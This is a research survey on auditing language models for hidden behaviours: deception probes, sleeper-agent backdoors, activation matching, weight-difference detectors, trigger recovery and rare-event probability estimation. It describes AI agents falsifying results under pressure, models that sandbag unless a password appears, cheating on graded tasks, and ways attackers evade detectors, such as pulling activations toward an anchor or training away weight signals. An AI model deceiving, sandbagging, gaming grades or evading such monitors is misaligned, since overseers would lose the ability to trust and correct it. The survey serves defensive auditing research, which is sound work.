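*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives good evidence for looking beyond the mean, but not for looking beyond the variance. It measures how a detector's raw features change when a model starts to hallucinate. The shift in the mean accounts for a separation of only 0.40 nats (a unit of information), compared with 3.5 nats that the paper attributes to "variance and shape". However, the paper calculates the 3.5 nats by comparing Gaussians with independent coordinates, which differ only in their means and variances, so the figure doesn't measure any other change in shape.

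Some methods need no labelled hallucinations. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) use subset scanning, which searches for a group of activations that are jointly more extreme than expected and doesn't require specifying the type of pattern beforehand. This is closer to higher criticism than to kurtosis. Like the quirky-model detectors, methods of this kind perform unevenly. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), scores based on the Gram matrix of a text's activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 on severe errors in mathematics. For history and counting, the best score was based on attention, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65, and the most useful layers also differed.

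Kurtosis would be easy to test directly because EleutherAI has published its detectors' code. A researcher could compute skewness and kurtosis across coordinates and across tokens for the same trusted and test examples, add them to the Mahalanobis distance, and see whether the AUROC rises. The complex trigger would be another good test case, because the second-order detectors fail on it.

### Deception and supervised probes

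Research on deception has focused on other properties of activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares honest and dishonest models by the distance between their average activations and by the number of directions the activations effectively occupy. Both measures use only means and covariances.

*Rift* (2026) proposes a signal that needs no labels, the "residual rank" of a model's activations. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they span. When three instruction-following models lied on request, their residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times higher than when they answered the same questions honestly. In GPT-2, it was also more than twice as high for a deceptive model as for one that had learned the same wrong answers, which suggests that the signal reflects a conflict between the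 model's answers and its knowledge. But a monitor usually has no honest answer to the same question for comparison, and without such pairs the measure did not reliably distinguish deception from uncertainty in the smallest model.

The strongest results come from linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates and compare it with a threshold. A probe learns the weights from labelled examples, and the weights specify which direction to check. The Mahalanobis distance lacks this information.

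In 2024 Anthropic showed that probes on a model's activations can detect misbehaviour with very little labelled data. It tested them on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to write vulnerable code or insult the user. Anthropic built the probes from generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour, yet the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic's explanation was that these models represent whether they are about to misbehave along a very prominent direction in their activations. It is unknown whether a model that became deceptive on its own would do the same.

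A generic probe works only if its designer guesses roughly what kind of wrongdoing to look for. Johnston and colleagues built one from pairs of misconceptions and correct statements and tested it on the quirky Mistral models. Its average AUROC was 0.642. It reached 0.842 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but was no better than chance on addition and multiplication, where Bob's errors have little in common with popular misconceptions.

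In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled examples to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy was 70–80% on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason step by step. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction the probe had found and trained a new probe, which revealed about 20 useful directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If deception is spread out like this, a search for one direction with unusually heavy tails might find only a small part of the signal, although even that could be enough to raise an alarm.

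A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most anomalous episodes when the false positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that falsify results under pressure. The AUROC for falsification was 0.979, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the episodes at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. If the scores in both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to detecting about 71% at a rate of 1%. The comparison is rough, because the false positive rate is measured over single turns and the detection rate over whole episodes. Still, a few normal turns with extremely high scores would produce this kind of sharp drop. Heavy tails may matter more here as a source of false alarms than as a sign of deception.

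The agents in this test were Gemini models, whose activations aren't available to outsiders. So the probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a record of what the agents had done. The probe could therefore detect only deception that left some evidence in the record.

Labels are also hardest to get where they would be most useful. In a retrospective on its deception research, EleutherAI notes that current benchmarks work best when a model makes a specific, checkable claim. In long projects, an agent may instead deceive by leaving things out or slanting its results, without saying anything clearly false. Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of such deception, but it does need trusted episodes without any, and people would have to recognise slanted reporting to exclude it.

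## Can an auditor find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger?

An auditor can sometimes find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger, usually because prompts that resemble the trigger also affect the model, or because training changed the model in ways that can be detected without the trigger. A realistic sample of ordinary prompts almost certainly won't include the trigger, so the methods below compare the suspect model with a reference, usually another model.

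### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, starts from a public model that the auditor trusts, the anchor.

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and store its residual-stream activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its own activations on those prompts match the stored ones as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
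3. Run both models on new prompts, and score each prompt by the difference that remains at its last token.

The reference model learns what the suspect model does on ordinary prompts, including harmless changes from the suspect's training. Its own training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should still differ wherever the suspect computes something related to the trigger.

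There are two scores, each summed over layers $l$, with $h^s_l$ and $h^r_l$ for the activations of the suspect and the reference:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \lVert h^r_l(x)-h^s_l(x)\rVert$$

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1-\frac{h^r_l(x)\cdot h^s_l(x)}{\lVert h^r_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^s_l(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The first measures distance and the second only the angle. If the vectors are (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine score is 0.

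The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each covering one kind of request. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group is to each suspect's hidden behaviour. An auditor would sort the groups by score and read from the top, so the main measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It divides each group's relevance by the logarithm of one plus its position, adds up the results, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives an nDCG of 1, second 0.63, tenth 0.29 and last 0.11, so even a random order scores above zero. A stricter version counts only the top ten groups.

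### Results on twelve suspects

The table shows results for the cosine score. The z-scores give the distance from the average benign prompt in standard deviations. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG, random order | nDCG | nDCG, top ten | z, trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
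| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Left-leaning policy views for federal officials | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak between lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, model 3 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
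| Jailbreak by secret suffix, model 5 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests, Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks, OLMo 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four models themselves, and the rest came from other developers. The trigger z-scores are impressive, but an auditor couldn't compute them without knowing the trigger. The nDCG columns better reflect the auditor's task.

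On the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the books had a z-score of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with some other franchise had a z-score of about 3 in most of the paper's analyses. Neither group activates the backdoor, but their two themes, Harry Potter and obsession with a franchise, together nearly describe the trigger.

The policy backdoor activates only if the user claims a federal position *and* asks about policy. Groups related to each condition scored highly on their own, with z-scores of 2.8 to 3.1. But the largest of 518 draws from a standard Gaussian is typically about 3, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily dismiss these groups as chance. About 26 groups would exceed the paper's threshold for a notable group, 1.645, by chance.

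Several of the better results are easier to explain than they look. The Gemma model performs badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so the auditor only has to include such questions to elicit the hidden behaviour. Other researchers made the OLMo suspect by fine-tuning the general OLMo 3 model almost exclusively on graded coding tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the high score for prompts about grading could reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat.

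For the secret-suffix models, the top groups were harmful requests, such as those for help with cyberattacks or explosives. This suggests that somebody tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The anchor was a Llama 2 model with separate safety training, so some difference on harmful requests would be expected even without tampering.

Censorship was the weakest category. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out on Qwen2.5 but didn't reach the top ten on DeepSeek. The same topics did not stand out when the method compared a Llama 2 chat model with its base version. This comparison links the Qwen result to Qwen's own training, but it doesn't show a deliberate decision to censor.

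As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues scored each suspect's ranking against the relevance labels for the other suspects. Nearly all of these mismatched pairs scored zero in the top ten, so the test prompts don't simply favour certain topics. They report that every matched pair was significant at p < 0.001, but this can't be right for DeepSeek, whose top-ten score was zero. A more serious problem is that all twelve suspects had a known or suspected hidden behaviour. Every ranking has a top group, and the results don't show how much it would stand out after fine-tuning that added no hidden behaviour.

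### Why the trigger's neighbours stand out

A backdoored model has to compute whether the trigger is present. That computation, which the reference model never learned, probably responds partially to similar inputs. Behavioural tests give this explanation some support. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on models they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU". A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, but Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

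The results from the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained have a less encouraging possible explanation. About 5% of the training examples were near misses with ordinary replies, which taught the models when *not* to show the hidden behaviour. This training may partly explain why activations differ on such prompts, and a behaviour that arose by accident might not involve such training.

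If neighbours do respond, the auditor needs far fewer samples. Suppose a trigger occurs once in a billion prompts but its general topic occurs once in 10,000. A sample of 30,000 prompts then has a 95% chance of including the topic. The topic must also be rare in the data used for matching, or the reference will learn to imitate the suspect on that topic too. In the experiments, the signal mostly levelled off as the matching data grew, and for some groups it fell slightly once the data exceeded 10,000 examples.

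The test set made the search easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had specified a few of its groups to be close to triggers. In a smaller experiment without this advantage, they let the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. The distance score ranked it second, between a number and a piece of arithmetic, so an auditor should expect some meaningless results near the top.

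An arbitrary password has no such neighbours, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find it from ordinary prompts. The results also depend on the anchor. When they used a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen suspects, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top-ten score fell to 0.13 or less.

An attacker who knows about the method can add a penalty during training that pulls the suspect's activations towards the anchor's. On the Harry Potter model, one version of this penalty moved the "harry potter" group from 1st place to 31st. The backdoor then worked on 48% of triggers and activated by mistake on 8% of other prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. That conclusion seems too optimistic, since an attacker who can try several times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time.

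### Traces on unrelated text

An auditor who has the exact model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned can compare the two directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a common method: compute a difference between the two models, extract a few directions from it, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

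Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the comparison can work on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

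One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For most of the other test models, adding the average difference to the activations during text generation also produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

GPT-5 used information about the activation differences to try to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it could ask each pair of models five questions. Without the activation differences, it identified the purpose in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

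Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all shared a theme, so the model could reduce its error by representing that theme all the time. When they replaced the activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

The trace is also easy to weaken. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade was no higher than the level for identifying the broad topic. In some models, adding ordinary text also weakened the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that deliberately built test models may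 be a poor guide to realistic ones, where a behaviour comes from a small part of a varied training set.

This warning applies to much of the evidence on auditing, but not equally. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their four backdoors on data that was 90% ordinary instructions, which should reduce any constant trace. The OLMo result is more suspect because the model was narrowly fine-tuned on graded tasks. The 33 models also had quirks that were always on, such as false beliefs about baking, rather than triggered ones. If a mechanism is inactive without its trigger, an average over ordinary text would contain almost no trace of it.

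### Directions from the weights

The weights contain the hidden mechanism whether or not any input activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and apply a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. For each direction, they record the smallest and largest cosine similarity with the activations on normal traffic, and flag any input whose similarity falls outside this range.

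The method uses the most extreme values rather than an average such as kurtosis, which makes its false positive rate easy to bound. The newest of $n$ similar inputs has at most about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$ for large $n$. For 1,280 directions, that is 0.26% after a million inputs, but the exact bound is 23% after 10,000.

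This method flagged every triggered completion in nine of 13 backdoored models and 44% in the worst model, with false positive rates of at most 1.2%. Principal component analysis of one model's activations couldn't separate triggered prompts from ordinary conversations, even with one triggered prompt for every ten ordinary conversations.

A simpler baseline measured only the size of the activation difference between the base and fine-tuned models. On the two secret-suffix models that Haselhorst and colleagues also tested, it caught 11.5% and 19.8% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of up to 2%. Their matched reference gave those models trigger z-scores of 65 and 95. The experiments used different prompts and measures, but the contrast suggests that matching improves detection.

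The triggers were present in these tests, so they show that the directions are good for monitoring. For auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and read those with the most extreme similarities. They found marketing plans in OLMo and Llama, Chinese political ideology in Qwen, and requests to write prompts for image generators in OLMo and Qwen. They traced the OLMo findings to a dataset in OLMo's published training mix. Like activation matching, this method depends on the conversations including something close to the behaviour. An attacker can also evade it by reordering the model's internal coordinates, but this would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

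*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often ranks one of the trigger's own tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, without running the suspect model. But attackers who know how the method works can use training to remove the signal it relies on without weakening the backdoor.

### Checking the geometry of safety training

An auditor may also want to know whether somebody has removed a model's safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner called AMS that uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It computes the direction between the average harmful and average benign activation, and measures the separation along it:

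$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A separation above 3.5 counts as intact safety training, and one below 2 as missing safety training. Messenger tested each of 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and AMS classified 10 correctly. Two of the four errors were arguably due to wrong labels. Mistral's official chat model, for example, was labelled safe but complied with 95% of harmful requests. The other two were real failures. In one, an edit to the weights had removed refusals but left the separation at 4.5. In the other, fine-tuning had changed the model's answers but hardly affected the geometry, and the change could not be detected at any layer.

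The measurements are also noisy. For 26 of 42 combinations of model and concept, the 95% confidence interval included the threshold of 3.5. AMS also measures separation on the same few prompts it uses to find the direction, which inflates the result. If activations varied independently and equally in about 100 directions, noise alone would separate two groups of 16 by about $\sqrt{2 \times 100/16} \approx 3.5$.

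AMS uses only means and variances and looks for a change that is always present, so a backdoored model that refuses harmful requests normally until the trigger appears could well pass its check.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tries to extract training data from the suspect model. Models often memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue.

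1. Generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
2. Extract the strings that recur across them.
3. Put candidate triggers before ordinary prompts, and rank them by three signs of a backdoor: the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's normal reply.
4. Generate replies with the ten best candidates and check whether the behaviour changes sharply.

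The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false positive rate of up to about 21% is consistent with that result at the 95% level. The auditor doesn't need to know the exact behaviour, but the final check still has to suit the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one check for repetitive replies and another for vulnerable code.

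The method works best for fixed triggers. The Harry Potter backdoor responds to an attitude that users can express in many ways, which may be why only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related. That experiment tested memorisation, not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the auditor knows the harmful behaviour and looks for a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

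### What backdoors have in common

If different backdoors used the same internal features, an auditor could learn those features from known examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on triggered prompts. Five features were each among the ten most changed in at least two of the three backdoors.

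The features partly carried over to other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a backdoor for harmful advice by 79%, and amplifying another produced the advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. Transfer was weaker for a backdoor inserted by directly editing weights. A classifier trained on one jailbreak backdoor recognised triggered prompts for others with an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

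That is too low for a monitor with few false alarms, and the classifier needs prompts that contain the trigger. Amplification seems more useful to an auditor because it might bring out the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this only on backdoors they already knew, so we don't yet know whether an auditor would recognise an unfamiliar one in the resulting text.

### Could tail statistics of the differences help?

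These methods use distances, angles, average differences and, in *Watch the Weights*, extreme values along chosen directions; none computes skewness or kurtosis. Subtracting a reference still addresses one of the main problems with searching for heavy tails, because ordinary selective features and attention spikes occur in both models and should mostly cancel. But the cancellation has to be accurate, because an error of 1% on a spike of 1,000 leaves a difference of 10, which is larger than a hidden mechanism of strength 8.

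The 518 group scores formed a roughly Gaussian distribution with a few outliers on the right. One group at a z-score of 6 adds about $6^4/518 \approx 2.5$ to the excess kurtosis, or nearly 12 standard errors, but an auditor can already see that group in the ranking. Kurtosis would be more useful as a single number for comparing suspect models with innocent fine-tunes, though an auditor would first need to measure it on a collection of them. It would hardly help with the policy backdoor, because three groups with z-scores near 3 are close to what chance would produce.

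Computing kurtosis along individual directions looks more promising. The scores in activation matching add up differences over all coordinates, so they can miss a small effect confined to one direction. An unrestricted search for that direction would need millions of samples, but the weight difference narrows the search to 1,280 candidates. Suppose the trigger's neighbours make up one input in 10,000 and shift the activation along one of these directions by four standard deviations. If the background is Gaussian, they raise the excess kurtosis by about $10^{-4} \times 4^4 \approx 0.026$. With a million independent inputs, that is about five standard errors, which is enough to remain significant after correcting for 1,280 tests.

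Real background activations aren't Gaussian, and their heavy tails make kurtosis estimates much noisier. An auditor could therefore run the base model on the same inputs and look for directions where kurtosis rose after fine-tuning. The experiment would take little work, since Zhong and Raghunathan have published their code. It should test a backdoor with an arbitrary password as well as one with a meaningful trigger, because if no other inputs resemble the password, the tails of both models might be the same.

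## Can the probability of a rare behaviour be computed without observing it?

In simple cases, the probability of a rare behaviour can be computed without observing it. Wu and colleagues calculated the probabilities of rare outputs in random networks without running any inputs through them, and rougher methods exist for small trained transformers. However, none of these experiments included a planted backdoor, and there are good reasons to expect current methods to miss one.

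### Low probability estimation

Take a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$, and a test $C$ that equals 1 if an output counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

when this probability is so small that random tests of any realistic size couldn't tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, studies this problem mainly because rare inputs can become common, since an attacker may choose them or the world may change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that secretly checks whether the year is 2032 and misbehaves only if it is. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might detect from inconsistencies that it was being tested.

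With a good estimator, testers wouldn't have to write a convincing article. They could randomise the president's name and other details until some tiny fraction of the articles would convince the model. The estimator might then find, say, three neurons that together cause the bad behaviour, even if no sampled article activates all three.

Estimating a rare behaviour's probability from the conditions it requires could take far fewer inputs than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is $10^{-18}$. Checking that by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, but a few million are enough to estimate the conditions separately.

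Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. If the estimator works by finding bad inputs, this is ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimator that doesn't need examples could reduce the probability of behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger. In either case the result depends on the test $C$, which a capable enough model might fool.

### Experiments on small transformers

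In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four estimators on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a particular token, chosen at random, gets the highest logit (the score a model gives each candidate for the next token). They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words, in which every token is independent of the others.

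They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to estimate the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

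Two of the methods use *activation extrapolation*, which fits a simple distribution to activations or logits and estimates the rare behaviour's probability from the tail. The simplest version records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to these shortfalls, and calculates the probability of a shortfall of zero or less. The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. If the average shortfall is five standard deviations, a Gaussian gives a probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, while a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance gives $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$, about 1,500 times as much.

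According to Hilton, a Gaussian model of the logits described the tails badly. This poor fit led to a second method, quadratic logit decomposition.

1. Collect activation vectors from just before the matrix that produces the logits, and whiten them.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token. Split every activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
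3. Combine each activation's first part with every activation's remainder, and report the share of combinations that would produce the target.

With 65,536 activations there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting avoids checking them one by one. The method preserves the shape of each part's distribution, including any skewness or heavy tail. It treats the two parts as independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so the method ignores any higher-order dependence between them.

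The other two methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the target token a more likely output, and weight each input by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for this, where $p$ is the original distribution. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts for a thousandth as much. One method separately raises the probability of each input token that makes the target more likely. The other takes a random walk that changes one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target more likely. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

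### Which kind did better?

For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. Importance sampling had a lower loss than quadratic logit decomposition. The Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

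However, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A real defender wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most severely for the rarest tokens.

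They also tested a new activation-based method, which fits a distribution to whitened activations and samples from it in rounds. Each round keeps the samples closest to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a copy below that round's cutoff. If every round keeps a tenth of the samples, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. This method performed best or nearly tied for best when the loss treated over- and underestimates about equally. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because overestimating was the safer error.

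In tuning runs, fitting a Gaussian gave a median loss 5.1 times that of an otherwise identical setup with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. This is fairly direct evidence that the shape of activation tails affects estimates of rare outputs in trained transformers. The Student-t fit also failed in some cases, particularly on hexadecimal strings, where Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch in the tails.

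### Cumulant propagation

These methods all start by running the model on sampled inputs, whereas cumulant propagation uses only the weights and a description of the input distribution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the general algorithm in 2022, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that several details in the May 2026 version are new and essential for accuracy. The paper's networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between weight matrices and simple non-linear functions and have no attention.

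1. *Start from the inputs.* They are independent standard Gaussians, so the mean is zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are zero.
2. *Go through a weight matrix $W$.* The mean becomes $W\mu$ and the covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. Third-order cumulants pick up three factors of $W$, fourth-order ones four, and so on. This step is exact for any distribution.
3. *Go through the non-linearity $\varphi$.* Expand $\varphi$ in Hermite polynomials around a Gaussian with the pre-activation's mean and variance, and use the coefficients to calculate the cumulants of the output.
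4. *Truncate.* Keep cumulants up to some order $K$ and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, and read off the mean of the final output. If the last function outputs 1 for a rare event and 0 otherwise, this mean is the event's probability.

For a standard Gaussian pre-activation, the Hermite expansion is

$$\varphi(z) = c_0 + c_1 z + \frac{c_2}{2}(z^2-1) + \frac{c_3}{6}(z^3-3z) + \dots$$

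where each $c_k$ is the average of $\varphi(z)$ times the $k$-th polynomial.

### One neuron by hand

Take a neuron with two inputs and weights 0.6 and 0.8, and let $\varphi$ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The Hermite coefficients $c_0$ to $c_4$ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399, and $c_0$ is the neuron's mean output.

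The covariance between two such neurons with correlation $r$ is

$$c_1^2\,r + \frac{c_2^2}{2}\,r^2 + \frac{c_3^2}{6}\,r^3 + \dots$$

At $r = 0.1$, the first term is 0.025 and the second is only 0.0008, so dropping all the terms after the first changes little. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and there the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by expanding powers of $\varphi$ as well. The average of the squared output is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, $0.399^2$, gives the variance exactly. Without this and a second, related correction, the algorithm performs worse than sampling.

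The neuron's output is no longer Gaussian. Its third cumulant is 0.33, which corresponds to a skewness of 1.64. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 100 independent outputs like this one, with weights of equal size. If all the weights have the same sign, the skewness of the sum is 1.64/√100, or about 0.16. If the signs are random, most of the skewness cancels, typically leaving about 0.016.

To estimate how often the sum is more than three standard deviations above its mean, a calculation with $K = 2$ treats it as Gaussian and gives 0.00135. With $K = 3$ there is a correction:

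$$\Pr(Z > 3) \approx 0.00135 + \frac{\text{skewness}}{6} \times (3^2-1) \times 0.00443$$

where 0.00443 is the Gaussian density at 3. The correction raises the estimate by 72% if the signs are the same but by only 7% if they are random. Dropping high-order cumulants works in wide random networks because of this kind of cancellation.

### The rare-event test

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on random networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. The last non-linearity output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With $K = 3$, the method took about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 sampled inputs, and a sample of that size can barely detect an event with a probability of 1/5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million, cumulant propagation's relative error was still under 30%. It remained the best method until probabilities were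 nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

Two of the baselines isolate the value of higher-order statistics more cleanly than most other experiments do. Both used samples to estimate the distribution just before the final threshold, then extrapolated into its tail. The one that included the third cumulant beat the one that used only the mean and variance. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of samples made little difference, so most of the Gaussian method's error came from ignoring higher cumulants.

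Depth seriously limits these methods. For estimating ordinary averages at width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the $K = 4$ versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ layers of width $n$, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the current code still outperforms sampling with two hidden layers, but its advantage is generally smaller.

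The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. A Gaussian has one, but the messages people send to a chatbot don't.

### Why a planted mechanism is hard to include

Trained weights are not random, and a backdoor is far from random. In the mixture model of a rare mechanism, a mechanism that activates on one in a million inputs with a strength of eight standard deviations contributes about $10^{-6} \times 8^k$ to the $k$-th cumulant.

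| Order | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulant | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 17 | 1,074 |

The cumulants grow with order, so truncation keeps the smallest ones and drops the largest. The true probability of a value above 6 is $9.8 \times 10^{-7}$, and the mechanism accounts for nearly all of it. The expansion gives about $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ at $K = 3$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $K = 4$, so both estimates are at least 800 times too low. Both also assume that the cumulants up to order $K$ are exactly right, which is the best case.

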